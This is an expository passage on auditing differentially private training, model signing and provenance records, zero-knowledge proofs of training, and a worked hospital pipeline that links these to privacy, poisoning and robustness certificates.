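3. The audit compares the two runs. Only the inputs to the noisy steps may differ, and only by as much as the program claims.

Suppose a program doubles the number of "refer" photographs before adding noise, but scales the noise for a change of 1. With 3 photographs in D and 4 in D′, the inputs to the noisy step are 6 and 8. They differ by 2, so the audit detects the bug and identifies the step where it occurs. An auditor who doesn't trust the noisy steps themselves can use a slower version of the test, which runs each one many times and estimates its privacy loss.

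| Library | Bugs that the audit found |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Clips the data, then calculates with the unclipped original |
| SmartNoise SQL | Uses a wrong formula to add up privacy losses |
| Synthcity | Bases a decision on a private value; can set the noise to zero |
| Diffprivlib | Ignores the upper limit of a feature when it sets the noise; reads the list of labels from private data |
| Private-PGM | Assumes that one record can change a score by 2, although it can change it by 4 |
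| MOSTLY AI | Counts two noisy steps as one; uses private data to decide which steps to run |
| dpmm | Reads the ranges of features from private data, in two algorithms |
| Opacus | Uses the private number of records to calculate the expected batch size |

These bugs differ in severity. In SmartNoise SDK, clipping fails, so a single extreme record can change the result by an unlimited amount. The wrong formula in SmartNoise SQL overstates the privacy loss, which reduces accuracy unnecessarily without weakening privacy. The Opacus bug matters mainly for small datasets, and only if the size of the dataset is private. If neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record, they have the same size, so the program may use it.

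The original research code had the right value, and the bug in Private-PGM apparently arose when someone moved the algorithm into the library. A later version can therefore be wrong even when the proof and the first program are correct.

Cebere and colleagues found no violations in the parts they tested of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, PipelineDP and Google's differential privacy library. They stopped testing each algorithm after finding one bug, so the other libraries may contain more bugs. They also tested records containing NaN ("not a number"), which can result from dividing zero by zero. Checking whether NaN is above a limit returns "false", so code that clips only values above the limit leaves NaN unchanged. Of the libraries tested with NaN, only Google's handled it consistently.

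Most of these mistakes lie in the code around the noise, where SampCert's proved noise programs wouldn't help. Cebere and colleagues recommend libraries such as OpenDP, which let programmers combine only approved steps and which track how far one record can change each result. Reed and Pierce's types use the same idea. Annamalai and colleagues point out that such type systems usually assume the noise programs are correct, so proved noise programs and checks on the surrounding code complement each other.

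### What an audit can refute

An auditor can also test a training program without reading its code. Suppose she trains 1,000 models with a patient's photograph and 1,000 without it, then guesses which models were trained with it. After allowing for chance, she guesses "present" for at least 60% of the models trained with the photograph and at most 5% of the others, a ratio of at least 12. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 12, or about 2.5, so a claim of ε = 1 is false.

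*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) explains that an audit always produces a lower limit of this kind, whereas a privacy proof gives an upper limit. If the hospital had claimed ε = 8, the result of 2.5 would be consistent with the claim but wouldn't confirm it, because the true value could be 20. A better audit might show this.

The number of training runs also limits what an audit can find. Even if the auditor identified all 2,000 models correctly, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 5.6. To refute a false claim of ε = 8, she would need to identify about 11,000 models of each kind without a mistake. Running a simple count that many times is feasible, but training a large language model that many times is not.

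A newer method needs only one training run. The auditor creates many artificial records, tosses a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data, and then guesses which were included. Xiang and colleagues show that the original version gives a loose lower limit even for simple Gaussian noise. Their analysis gives higher limits, but they find that one run isn't enough for some kinds of private algorithm.

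Researchers disagree about what a passed audit means. Cebere and colleagues say that it covers only the datasets and the paths through the program that were tested. Annamalai and colleagues go too far when they write that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, users can be confident, at a chosen level such as 95%, that the program satisfies it. The 95% accounts for bad luck in the auditor's sample, but not for the possibility that she chose the wrong photograph or a weak way of guessing. The hospital should therefore run such an audit after every change to its training code and treat a failure as proof of a bug. Even if the audit passes, the hospital still needs the privacy theorem and a check that the code follows it.

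## Recording and proving how a model was produced

A regulator who receives the hospital's mole classifier gets a file of numbers. The regulator can't tell from the file which photographs the hospital trained on, or whether the training program clipped each gradient before adding noise. Checking such claims requires evidence from the training run. A signed record takes the least computation to produce, and protected hardware makes it harder to fake. A cryptographic proof removes most of the need to trust the trainer, but takes much more computation.

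### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short code. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Capitalising the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the code identifies one exact sequence of bytes.

An auditor who repeats the hospital's training on another machine may get slightly different parameters because of rounding. The hashes would then differ, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the hospital lied.

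A hash also doesn't show who published a file. To show that, the hospital uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and it publishes the matching public key. Anyone can then check that the signer held the private key and that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

A model usually consists of several files, such as weights, settings and a tokenizer. If the hospital signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the current weights with an outdated settings file, and every signature would still be valid. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a format that prevents this. The signer makes a list of all the files with their hashes, then signs the whole list. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.)

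### An attestation for one training run

An attestation adds a statement about how someone made the file. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list six things to record about a training run: the data, the code, the software environment, the settings, the hardware and the run itself. For the hospital, a simplified attestation might look like this, with shortened hashes:

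```
subject:
  file:              mole-model.safetensors
  sha256:            9f2c...
statement:
  data:              mole photographs, version 3
    salted_sha256:   41ab...
  code:              train.py, commit 7d03...
  software:          container image c8e1...
  settings:
    steps:           1000
    sampling_rate:   0.01
    clipping_limit:  1.0
    noise_multiplier: 4.0
  hardware:          one A100, driver version 550
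  run:
    started:         2026-09-14 08:02
    finished:        2026-09-14 09:47
    log_sha256:      e5d8...
signature:           hospital training server, 6b1f...
```

The subject's hash ties the statement to one exact file. If someone swaps the model for another with the same name, the hashes no longer match.

Publishing an ordinary hash of the dataset would break differential privacy. The observer in the earlier guessing game could hash the dataset with and without the photograph she is unsure about, compare each hash with the published one, and know for certain whether the patient was included. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long secret random number, called a salt, to the data before hashing.

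The random seed that generates the training noise also has to stay secret, since anyone who knows it can recompute the noise. Tan and colleagues suggest recording only a hash of the seed. A hash doesn't hide a 32-bit seed, because an attacker can try all four billion possibilities.

### A log that reveals later changes

The hospital can still replace an embarrassing signed attestation with a new one and sign that too. A transparency log makes such a replacement visible. It is a public list, usually organised as a Merkle tree, to which its operator can only add entries.

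Suppose the log has four entries. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and combines these into a single hash called the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so anyone who saved the old root will notice. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the operator only needs to supply the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the checker can then compute the root from entry 3. For a log of a million entries, the operator needs to supply only 20 hashes.

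The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so users need to compare roots with one another. The log also doesn't verify that statements are true, but it keeps a fixed record of who claimed what, so the hospital can't quietly revise its claims after a patient complains.

### in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore

Three open projects provide most of these parts for ordinary software, and developers are adapting them to models.

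- in-toto defines a common format for attestations and lets a project owner specify who must carry out each step, and in what order. The hospital could require a dermatologist to sign the labelled dataset and the training server to sign the model, and check that the server trained on exactly the dataset the dermatologist signed.
- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a format for recording how a build service produced a file, along with levels of protection. At the first level, a record exists. At the second, the build service signs it. At the third, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.
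- Sigstore provides signing credentials and a public log called Rekor. Instead of guarding a key for years, a developer can log in with an existing account and receive a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The user who checks the signature states which account should have signed.

So far, provenance tools for models are mainly used to sign finished files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a library that works with Sigstore, ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also adopted the signing format.

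These signatures prove less than the hospital's attestation would. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a successful check shows that NVIDIA published the model and that nobody has tampered with it. It doesn't show how NVIDIA trained the model. In June 2025, adding the sources of the training data and the hardware to the format was still future work, according to Maruseac and colleagues. Recording the training itself is at an earlier stage. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) mentions that SLSA was beginning to see some use for fine-tuning.

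### Atlas

Suppose the hospital rents a cloud provider's computer to train its model. An employee of the provider could change the data or skip training steps and still write a record that looks correct. Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs, is designed for this situation. It runs the training in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps its memory encrypted and inaccessible to the machine's owner. The processor can also issue a signed report with hashes of the software it has loaded.

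For each stage of the work, such as cleaning the data or training, Atlas does the following:

1. It hashes every file that goes in and asks a verification service to check it.
2. It checks the machine's hardware and software, then runs the stage inside the protected environment and records settings and changes to the model's weights.
3. It hashes every file that comes out.
4. It signs the complete record with a key generated inside the protected hardware, so the provider's employees never hold the key.
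5. It includes the hash of each input's own attestation and sends the new record to a log based on Rekor.

Step 5 links the records into a chain. A regulator can trace the final model back to the training run, then to the cleaned photographs, and then to the originals. The verification service first checks the signatures and compares the files with known good hashes. It then checks the reports from the protected hardware, and finally follows the chain as far back as the regulator's policy requires.

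Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype of Atlas while fine-tuning two small language models, BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results. Atlas made training less than 8% slower, and caching reduced verification time by up to half. They describe the tests as preliminary. They analysed its security by reasoning about the design, not by attacking the prototype.

The argument assumes that the processor works correctly and has no known vulnerabilities. It doesn't cover physical attacks on the machine or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Graphics processors are a more practical problem. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the graphics processor, but Spoczynski and colleagues say that support for attesting the graphics processor itself is still a challenge. They also leave training across several machines to future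 work. For most large models, the record would therefore not cover the graphics processors, which do nearly all the arithmetic.

### A gate before deployment

An attestation offers protection only if someone checks it. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every model, dataset or software package must pass before an organisation trains with it or deploys it. The supplier provides the training record as well as release claims, such as the file format, whether the files contain code, the results of malware scans and the permissions the model needs. Suppliers issue the training claims as in-toto attestations and sign them through Sigstore.

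Suppose the hospital downloads a pretrained image model from a public site. The file is unsigned, and its format allows code to run as soon as a program loads it. The gate rejects the format, scans the file for embedded scripts and quarantines it. It also records what is missing, so the supplier can sign the model or repackage it in a safer format. If the hospital has a sandbox (an isolated test machine), it can load the model there, and the gate blocks the model if it tries to open network connections or start other programs.

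The proposal is a four-page position paper with no measurements. Tan and colleagues plan to test how many known attacks the gate would stop, how much delay it adds and how often it quarantines harmless files. Whether anyone uses the gate may depend on the last figure, because most public models have incomplete records, and staff who have to clear dozens of harmless files a week will probably start approving them unread. The gate also can't reliably detect subtle backdoors, which are hidden in the weights and don't need malicious code.

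### Three grades of evidence

| Evidence | What the regulator has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A signed statement | The signer's honesty and control of the key | Almost none |
| Execution in protected hardware | The chip maker, the software that ran and the absence of physical attacks | Under 8% more training time in Atlas |
| A zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof | Seconds to minutes for every training step |

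If the hospital only had to sign a statement, it could train on one dataset and name another. Protected hardware prevents this if the attested software hashes the data it uses. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital can prove to the regulator that the calculation was correct, whatever machine it used, without revealing the photographs or the weights.

### How a proof of training works

Before training, the hospital publishes commitments to its data, starting parameters and settings. A commitment, like a salted hash, fixes the contents without revealing them. After each training step, the hospital has to prove that the new parameters follow from the old ones and the committed data.

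The proof relies on the fact that two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. Suppose someone claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 4x + 2. The correct answer is x² + 3x + 2, and the two expressions agree only at x = 0. A checker who picks x at random from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values will almost certainly find the mistake with a single calculation. Proof systems encode tables of numbers as polynomials, so a few random checks can confirm a large matrix multiplication without repeating it. Random masking keeps the numbers hidden.

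Functions such as softmax don't fit this scheme, so the hospital proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values. All the arithmetic also has to use whole numbers, so the program multiplies every value by a fixed scale and rounds the result. The proof therefore covers a rounded version of training, and the hospital has to release the model that this version produces.

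The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single prediction because it runs for a long time, often uses randomness, and consists of steps that each depend on the one before. VeriML, an early system, reduced the work by proving only randomly chosen steps. This catches a trainer who cheats throughout, but if the hospital altered one of 1,000 steps and the regulator checked 100 of them, the alteration would go unnoticed 90% of the time.

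### What the proofs cost

Two recent systems prove that fine-tuning was done correctly with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weight matrices and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to each of some of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA with rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million, so there is much less to prove.

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a protocol for proving that every calculation in a training step was done correctly: the model's output, the gradients and the update. They tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one A100 graphics processor. The protocol doesn't prove how the trainer selected the training examples.

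In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the trainer commits to a list of records with their sources and licences, and proves that every batch comes from that list. The regulator can either recompute the selection of records from a published seed or accept a proof that keeps the selection secret and takes about 6% longer to produce. The trainer can also prove that it respected a quota, for example that at most 5% of the examples were medical. The system combines the proofs of all the steps into one.

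The table compares these systems with three earlier ones, whose costs Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected from the original papers.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Image network, 3.5 million parameters | One training step | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | Image network, 10.1 million | One training step | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 0.13 s |
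| Confidential-DPproof | Linear classifier, 41,000 | A DP-SGD training run | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| zkLoRA | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion | One LoRA step on one example | 122 s, plus 156 s for commitments | 1.9 s |
| zkLoRA | OPT, 13 billion | One LoRA step on one example | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 3.7 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, rank 8 | Size not stated | One LoRA step | 16.8 s | 0.008 s |
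| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, rank 16 | Size not stated | One LoRA step | 31.2 s | not stated |

With zkLoRA, 1,000 steps of one example each would take three to nine days if the trainer had to repeat all the commitments at every step. With Verifiable Fine-Tuning at rank 8, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours on one machine, and the regulator could then check the entire run in less than 0.2 seconds.

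Akgül and colleagues used batches of 64 examples, yet they report a much shorter proving time than Liao and colleagues do for a single example. They don't name the model they fine-tuned, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from a better method and how much from a smaller model.

The rounded arithmetic reduced the model's quality, raising perplexity by 2.2% to 2.5% at rank 8. The proof also accepts any update within a small tolerance of the correct one. A dishonest trainer could therefore introduce a small error at each step, and errors in the same direction could add up over thousands of steps.

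Proving time depends on more than the number of parameters. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove a training step for an image network of about 10 million parameters, while a system called zkDL took under a second for a simpler network with 10 million.

Confidential-DPproof is the system closest to the hospital's needs, because it proves that training satisfied differential privacy. The proof took 100 hours for a linear classifier, and the regulator had to stay connected throughout. Proving this for a language model trained from scratch is far from practical. VaultGemma's training processed about 52 billion sequences, so even at one second per sequence, a single processor would need over 1,600 years to prove the run.

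All these proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions. Liao and colleagues, for example, assume that nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, but a large quantum computer could. The regulator also has to check that the equations describe the whole training step. If a programmer leaves out the equation for clipping, a trainer who never clips can still produce a valid proof.

### Valid records of bad models

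An accurate record can still describe a poisoned model. If a dishonest contributor adds photographs with a white square before the hospital hashes its dataset, the hash, the signature and even a zero-knowledge proof will be valid. They show that the data didn't change after the hospital committed to them, but not that the data were sound at that point. Someone has to check the photographs and their sources before the hospital commits to the dataset, while they can still be excluded.

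Some statements also can't be proved by computation. The hospital may attest that every patient gave consent, but no calculation on the photographs can confirm it. The hospital could also train 50 models, release the one it likes best and attach a valid proof for that run.

Anyone who steals the signing key can issue attestations in the hospital's name. The log helps if the hospital monitors it for entries it didn't make. Short-lived certificates reduce the risk of key theft, but attackers can instead target the accounts and services that can request them.

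Provenance checks can miss malicious code. In May 2026, attackers got malicious code into the release process of TanStack, a collection of web programming libraries, and published 84 malicious packages (SLSA, 2026). The packages carried attestations that pointed to the correct source repository and release process, so a user who checked only their origin would have accepted them. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, calls them the first malicious packages with valid SLSA provenance on npm, a large public software registry. A compromised model could also carry valid provenance if an attacker controlled part of its training pipeline.

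Even a complete and honest record of how a model was produced doesn't show how the model behaves. Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a finished model performs, without proving how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with texts of 512 tokens. They added up timings of the separate operations and didn't time a complete proof.

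The work required doesn't grow with the length of training, so the approach is practical for much larger models than a proof of every training step. But it checks only the texts the auditor picks, so it can miss a backdoor just as an ordinary accuracy test can.

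## A worked pipeline that joins certificates to provenance

Signed records can support the assumptions behind a certificate's proof, such as that the training program clipped each gradient or that the deployed weights are the ones the verifier checked. The pipeline below, which nobody has built, uses invented numbers to show how records and proofs could fit together.

One hundred hospitals each sign and contribute about 2,000 photographs of moles. A coordinator trains one model on each hospital's photographs with DP-SGD, and the 100 models vote "refer", "harmless" or "retake". Each model is a Lipschitz network, so its vote comes with a certified radius. The pipeline is meant to prevent a few corrupted hospitals or a small change to a photograph from altering the label, and to limit what the models reveal about any patient. These restrictions make learning harder, so the vote would probably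 be less accurate than one ordinary model trained on all 200,000 photographs.

### Premises and the records that support them

| Certificate | Premise | Record that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Each hospital's photographs reach only one model | The hospital's signature on a list of data hashes; the list of keys and parts |
| Poisoning | Corrupting one hospital leaves the other 99 models unchanged | Code version, a hashed seed for each model, hashes of the weights |
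| Poisoning | The 100 keys belong to independent hospitals | Licence numbers, owners, and who checked them |
| Privacy | The program knows which photographs show the same patient | Coded patient numbers and the rule for linking them |
| Privacy | Each patient enters a batch at random with probability q | Sampling method and sampling rate |
| Privacy | The program clips each patient's gradient and adds enough noise | Clipping limit, noise multiplier and number of steps, from an attested run |
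| Robustness | The verifier checked the deployed model | Hashes of the weights and of the code that prepares photographs |
| Robustness | The proof allows for rounding in the deployed program | Verifier version, numerical precision, runtime and hardware |

The random seeds have to meet the requirements of two proofs. The poisoning proof compares the actual training with a run in which some hospitals sent different data, and the models that don't use those hospitals' data must come out the same. Each model therefore needs its own seed, chosen without looking at any other hospital's photographs. The privacy proof requires the seeds to stay secret. The seeds meet both requirements because they are long and random, and the coordinator records only their hashes.

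The privacy records have to come from the training run. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that a training algorithm can pass every black-box audit and still have no differential privacy guarantee. It also offers a check that takes less computation for convex problems, such as fitting a linear classifier. With 2,000 records, the checker would compute 2,000 gradients and 11 sets of random noise, which is less computation than the fastest known training method needs. The result doesn't extend to neural networks.

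### One hospital, one vote

Deep Partition Aggregation normally uses pixel sums to assign photographs to parts, so a dishonest hospital could aim 26 false photographs at 26 different parts and overturn a vote of 70 to 20, which tolerates only 25 changed parts. If the coordinator instead uses the signatures to put everything from one hospital into one part, each hospital can change only one vote. The same 70 to 20 vote then tolerates 25 corrupted hospitals, even if they send 50,000 false photographs between them. Replacing a photograph also counts as one change instead of two, because the new photograph goes into the same part as the old one.

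The formula for the vote stays the same, but the signatures let it count hospitals instead of records.

The coordinator can also cover changes to the patient's photograph by following PECAN and counting only the "refer" votes with a large enough certified radius. Suppose 60 of the 70 "refer" votes hold for every ℓ2 change of up to 0.3. In the worst case, the other 40 models all vote "harmless", so the joint certificate covers 10 corrupted hospitals.

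### One attacker with many names

Signatures don't prove that two keys belong to different people. If joining takes only an email address, one attacker can register 26 sham clinics among the 100 contributors and overturn the vote. This is called a Sybil attack. No calculation on the photographs can rule it out, so someone has to check each key against a register of licensed hospitals.

Real hospitals may also share a weak point, such as a labelling company. If 30 of them use the same one, a single dishonest employee there can corrupt 30 parts. A record of who labelled each photograph would show this overlap, and the coordinator could then put all 30 hospitals into one part. That leaves 71 models, so even a unanimous vote would tolerate only 35 corrupted parts. However, the certificate would match how an attack could happen.

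### Small and unlike hospitals

Partitioning by hospital gives a clinic with 50 photographs the same vote as a hospital with 5,000. The clinic's model will probably be much less accurate, as Levine and Feizi found for models trained on small parts. The coordinator can merge small clinics into larger parts. A corrupted clinic then spoils its whole group's vote, but that is still only one vote.

Differences between hospitals are harder to deal with. Random parts of one large dataset resemble each other, whereas one hospital may treat mostly children and another may use an unusual camera. Suppose only eight hospitals have seen enough cases of a rare, dangerous mole to recognise it. The vote on such a mole might be 92 to 8 for "harmless". If ties go to "refer", this wrong answer would be certified against 41 corrupted hospitals. A model trained on every hospital's photographs might have learned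 to recognise the mole from the eight hospitals' combined cases.

Starting every model from the same pretrained network would help with both problems, but a backdoor in that network could reach all 100 votes.

### Linking photographs to patients

Suppose each model satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and the patient as the unit. A patient who attended one hospital influences one model, so the limit on that patient's privacy loss is ε = 1 even if all 100 models are published. A patient who attended three hospitals influences three models, so the limit rises to ε = 3. An observer who starts out 50% sure that the patient's data was used could then become 95% sure, instead of 73%.

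To find such patients, the coordinator has to link records across hospitals. A ten-digit patient number is as easy to guess from its ordinary hash as a short seed is. The hospitals can instead use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and leave the key with an outside body.

Keeping each patient's photographs from the first hospital that submits them and deleting the rest would limit the privacy loss to ε = 1 but invalidate the poisoning certificate. A dishonest hospital could claim to have treated everyone, and the coordinator would then delete photographs from the other 99 parts, so one corrupted hospital could change every model.

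Both proofs still hold if the links don't depend on what the hospitals submit. For example, a public insurer could assign every patient to one hospital in advance. Otherwise the coordinator has to limit the number of hospitals per patient in some other way and report the larger ε.

### The certificate as a signed statement

An attestation for the joint certificate could look like this, with shortened hashes:

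```
subject:
  file:                vote-of-100-models.list
  sha256:              c41e...
statement:
  property:            the vote keeps its label
  threat_model:        up to 10 hospitals send any data, and the
                       photograph changes by up to 0.3 (l2)
  method:              one model per hospital; Lipschitz check
                       with a rounding allowance, version 1.4
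  result:              62.0% of 5,000 test photographs have a
                       correct and certified label
  failure_probability: 0 for each certificate; 5% that the rate for
                       similar new photographs is not 60.7-63.3%
  premises:
    hospital_keys:     8e07...
    training_records:  d2b9...
    test_photographs:  17fa...  (salted)
    preparation_code:  63bd...
    runtime:           ONNX Runtime, 32-bit, container a90c...
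  expires:             2027-10-01, or when a model, the preparation
                       code, the runtime or the list of keys changes
signature:             testing laboratory, 52c8...
```

The failure probability of zero applies only if the premises hold. With randomized smoothing in place of Lipschitz networks, this field would contain α.

A privacy attestation needs different fields. Its property is (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and its threat model is an observer who knows every other patient's record. It must also specify the unit of privacy and the rule for neighbouring datasets, but it needs no test photographs. The guarantee for a released model never expires, but a later release based on the same patients' data raises their total privacy loss above the attested amount.

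### A release check

Suppose a regulator must decide whether the hospitals may use the models. Tan and colleagues' gate can allow, quarantine or block, and the regulator can make the same three decisions about each claim.

1. She hashes the 100 model files and the preparation code. The hashes match.
2. She follows each model back to a signed dataset. All the signatures are valid, but a company register shows that two of the hospitals have the same owner. Corrupting that owner would change two votes, so she reduces the claim from 10 hospitals to 9 independent owners.
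3. She recalculates the privacy loss from the recorded settings. The coordinator's accountant assumed random sampling, but the training record shows that the program shuffled the data. In the earlier hospital example this was the difference between an ε of 0.3 and one of 3.3. She quarantines the privacy claim.
4. She repeats the robustness check on 100 randomly chosen certificates, using the stated runtime, and all of them hold. If 3% of the certificates were false, a sample of this size would miss them all only about 5% of the time.

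The coordinator can now state a larger ε or retrain with random sampling. They could not have found this mistake by checking the weights or the accuracy scores.

### Renewing certificates after a change

| Change | Poisoning | Privacy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all models on one new dataset | Lost, because one supplier now influences every vote | Kept for the original patients; people in the new data need their own guarantee | Check every model again |
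| Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) | Kept if the program treats each model separately; count the votes again | Kept | Check every model again |
| New runtime | Count the votes again | Kept | Calculate a new rounding allowance |
| A 101st hospital joins | Train one model and count again | Kept for patients who did not attend the new hospital | Check the new model |
| Second release from the same patients | Count the new models' votes | Two releases with ε = 1 give ε = 2 | Check the new models |

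The privacy guarantee is the most durable of the three because it covers anything that people compute from the models without using the data again. But many quantization tools use sample inputs to choose how to round, and if those inputs are patients' photographs, the guarantee doesn't cover the result. If the coordinator uses the same photographs to quantize every model, the hospital that supplied them can also influence every vote.

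Partitioning makes it easy to add a hospital because the other 100 models stay as they are. At worst, the new model votes "harmless", so a 70 to 20 vote becomes 70 to 21 and tolerates 24 corrupted hospitals instead of 25.

### What exists and what is only proposed

| Part of the pipeline | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signatures on finished models | In use |
| Privacy enforced by attested code, for counting words | In use at Google |
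| Attested training, fine-tuning and evaluation | Prototype |
| Attested DP-SGD, with one record as the unit | Prototype |
| Robustness proofs that hide the weights | Prototypes, for one image at a time |
| Robustness guarantees in a provenance record | Future work for the developers of Atlas |
| The whole pipeline | Illustration |

Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that Atlas could measure robustness, fairness or resistance to backdoors and add the results to its chain of records. Their prototype doesn't do this, but its hardware attestations already have an expiry time.

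Google's example shows how attestation can improve a guarantee. Google wanted to find commonly typed words that it was missing. Previously, each phone added noise to its data before uploading it, in case someone at the server looked at individual data. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports that this gave only ε = 10 per device per day against someone with access to the server. In the newer system, phones encrypt their data so that only approved programs in protected hardware can read it, and those programs add noise to the totals. Outsiders can check the programs, and the guarantee improves to ε = ln 3 per device, so an observer's odds can at most triple. The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google plans to extend the approach to training models.

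For training, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests that a named program produced a model, dataset or test score from named inputs. The program runs in a protected virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor that can attest to its own configuration. Atlas lacked this part.

Large datasets stay on an unprotected disk, where someone could alter a record between two reads. The program therefore hashes each record together with its position when reading it, then multiplies the hashes. The product is the same whatever order the program samples the records in, so this single number identifies the dataset.

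Chantasantitam and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning and evaluating models of up to 8 billion parameters, and report an overhead below 11% for common operations. The overhead was much higher for some work on datasets. Calculating statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes, compared with 332 without the measurements. This is an increase of 74%, which they report as an overhead of 42.5% because they divide the extra time by the new total. When the dataset fitted into protected memory, as a hospital's 2,000 small photographs easily would, one ordinary hash was enough and the overhead was about 0.02%.

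### Checking private training on ordinary graphics processors

Most graphics processors don't support attestation, so Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, use an untrusted one to compute and clip the gradients, while a protected main processor keeps the model, adds the noise and recomputes a random 10% of the steps. The graphics processor must commit to each result before that step can be selected for checking. Fine-tuning language models this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than with ordinary DP-SGD, whereas running everything on the protected processor took at least eight times as long.

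A trainer who falsified 40 steps would escape every check only about 1.5% of the time, but one who falsified a single step would escape 90% of the time. Ge and colleagues show how much that could matter. If M of T steps are false and the dataset has N records, ε can grow in the worst case by a factor of about

√(1 + (M/T)(4N² − 1)).

For one hospital with 2,000 photographs and 1,000 steps, a single false step could multiply ε by about 126.

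Ge and colleagues argue that a trainer who wants a more accurate model has no reason to falsify steps. In their tests, falsifying 50 steps to steer the model towards a non-private one raised scores by less than one point on five of six tasks and by 2.3 points on the other. Membership inference didn't become measurably easier. They acknowledge that these tests don't cover an insider who wants to expose one patient. To guard against that, the hospitals would have to check every step.

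The two processors also round differently, so the check must tolerate small discrepancies. Ge and colleagues limit the total discrepancy, because a dishonest trainer could otherwise hide many small changes within the tolerance. The limits apply to one combination of hardware and software, which is another reason for an attestation to expire when either changes.

### Robustness proofs that hide the model

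The hospitals may want to prove robustness without publishing their weights. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) does this with a zero-knowledge proof that CROWN's bounds are correct. The prover searches for good linear bounds outside the proof and then proves only that they are valid. For an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, it is enough to compare the line and the curve at the two ends of the interval and at the two points where their slopes are equal.

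Their largest network classifies handwritten digits and has 2.9 million parameters. With ReLU, one proof took 226 seconds to produce and 10 seconds to check, while CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds. Proofs for all 100 of the hospitals' models would take over six hours per photograph on one processor core. The implementation leaves out the masking that makes the proofs zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues expect masking to add only a small constant factor.

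The proof covers a version of the calculation in rounded whole numbers. In tests it confirmed every CROWN certificate the researchers tried, but they haven't proved that the rounded version always matches the original model. They point to Azkaban, a system developed at the same time, which accounts for the rounding but is slower.

The person checking the proof also has to see the photograph. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) hide the photograph too by having its owner and the model's owner compute the bounds together, which took between 0.1 and 200 seconds. But their security proof assumes that both owners follow the protocol honestly, and outsiders can't check the result afterwards. A hospital could use this method to test a supplier's model on its own patients' data, but not to convince a regulator.

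None of this shows that a later diagnosis came from the vote. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that attesting which code a machine has loaded doesn't establish that the code ran or produced a particular output. A server could load all 100 models and take its answer from only one of them.

### When records reveal patients

Detailed records make a certificate easier to check, but they can weaken the privacy they are meant to support. For example, the coordinator might publish the seed that selects the batches so that anyone can confirm the random sampling. An observer could then work out which batches a given photograph would have entered, and the sampling would no longer add privacy. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes a similar constraint for training across many phones, where some private algorithms require that the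 coordinating program doesn't know which devices take part in each round.

Simple facts can be just as revealing. A record that a village clinic contributed three photographs on a certain day narrows down whose they are. Exact statistics about the dataset aren't differentially private either, even if protected hardware attests that they are correct.

To reduce these leaks, the hospitals can publish salted hashes and keep the detailed records where only the regulator's approved program can read them. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can delete the photograph and its salt. The hash remains in the public log, but nobody can link it to the photograph any more.

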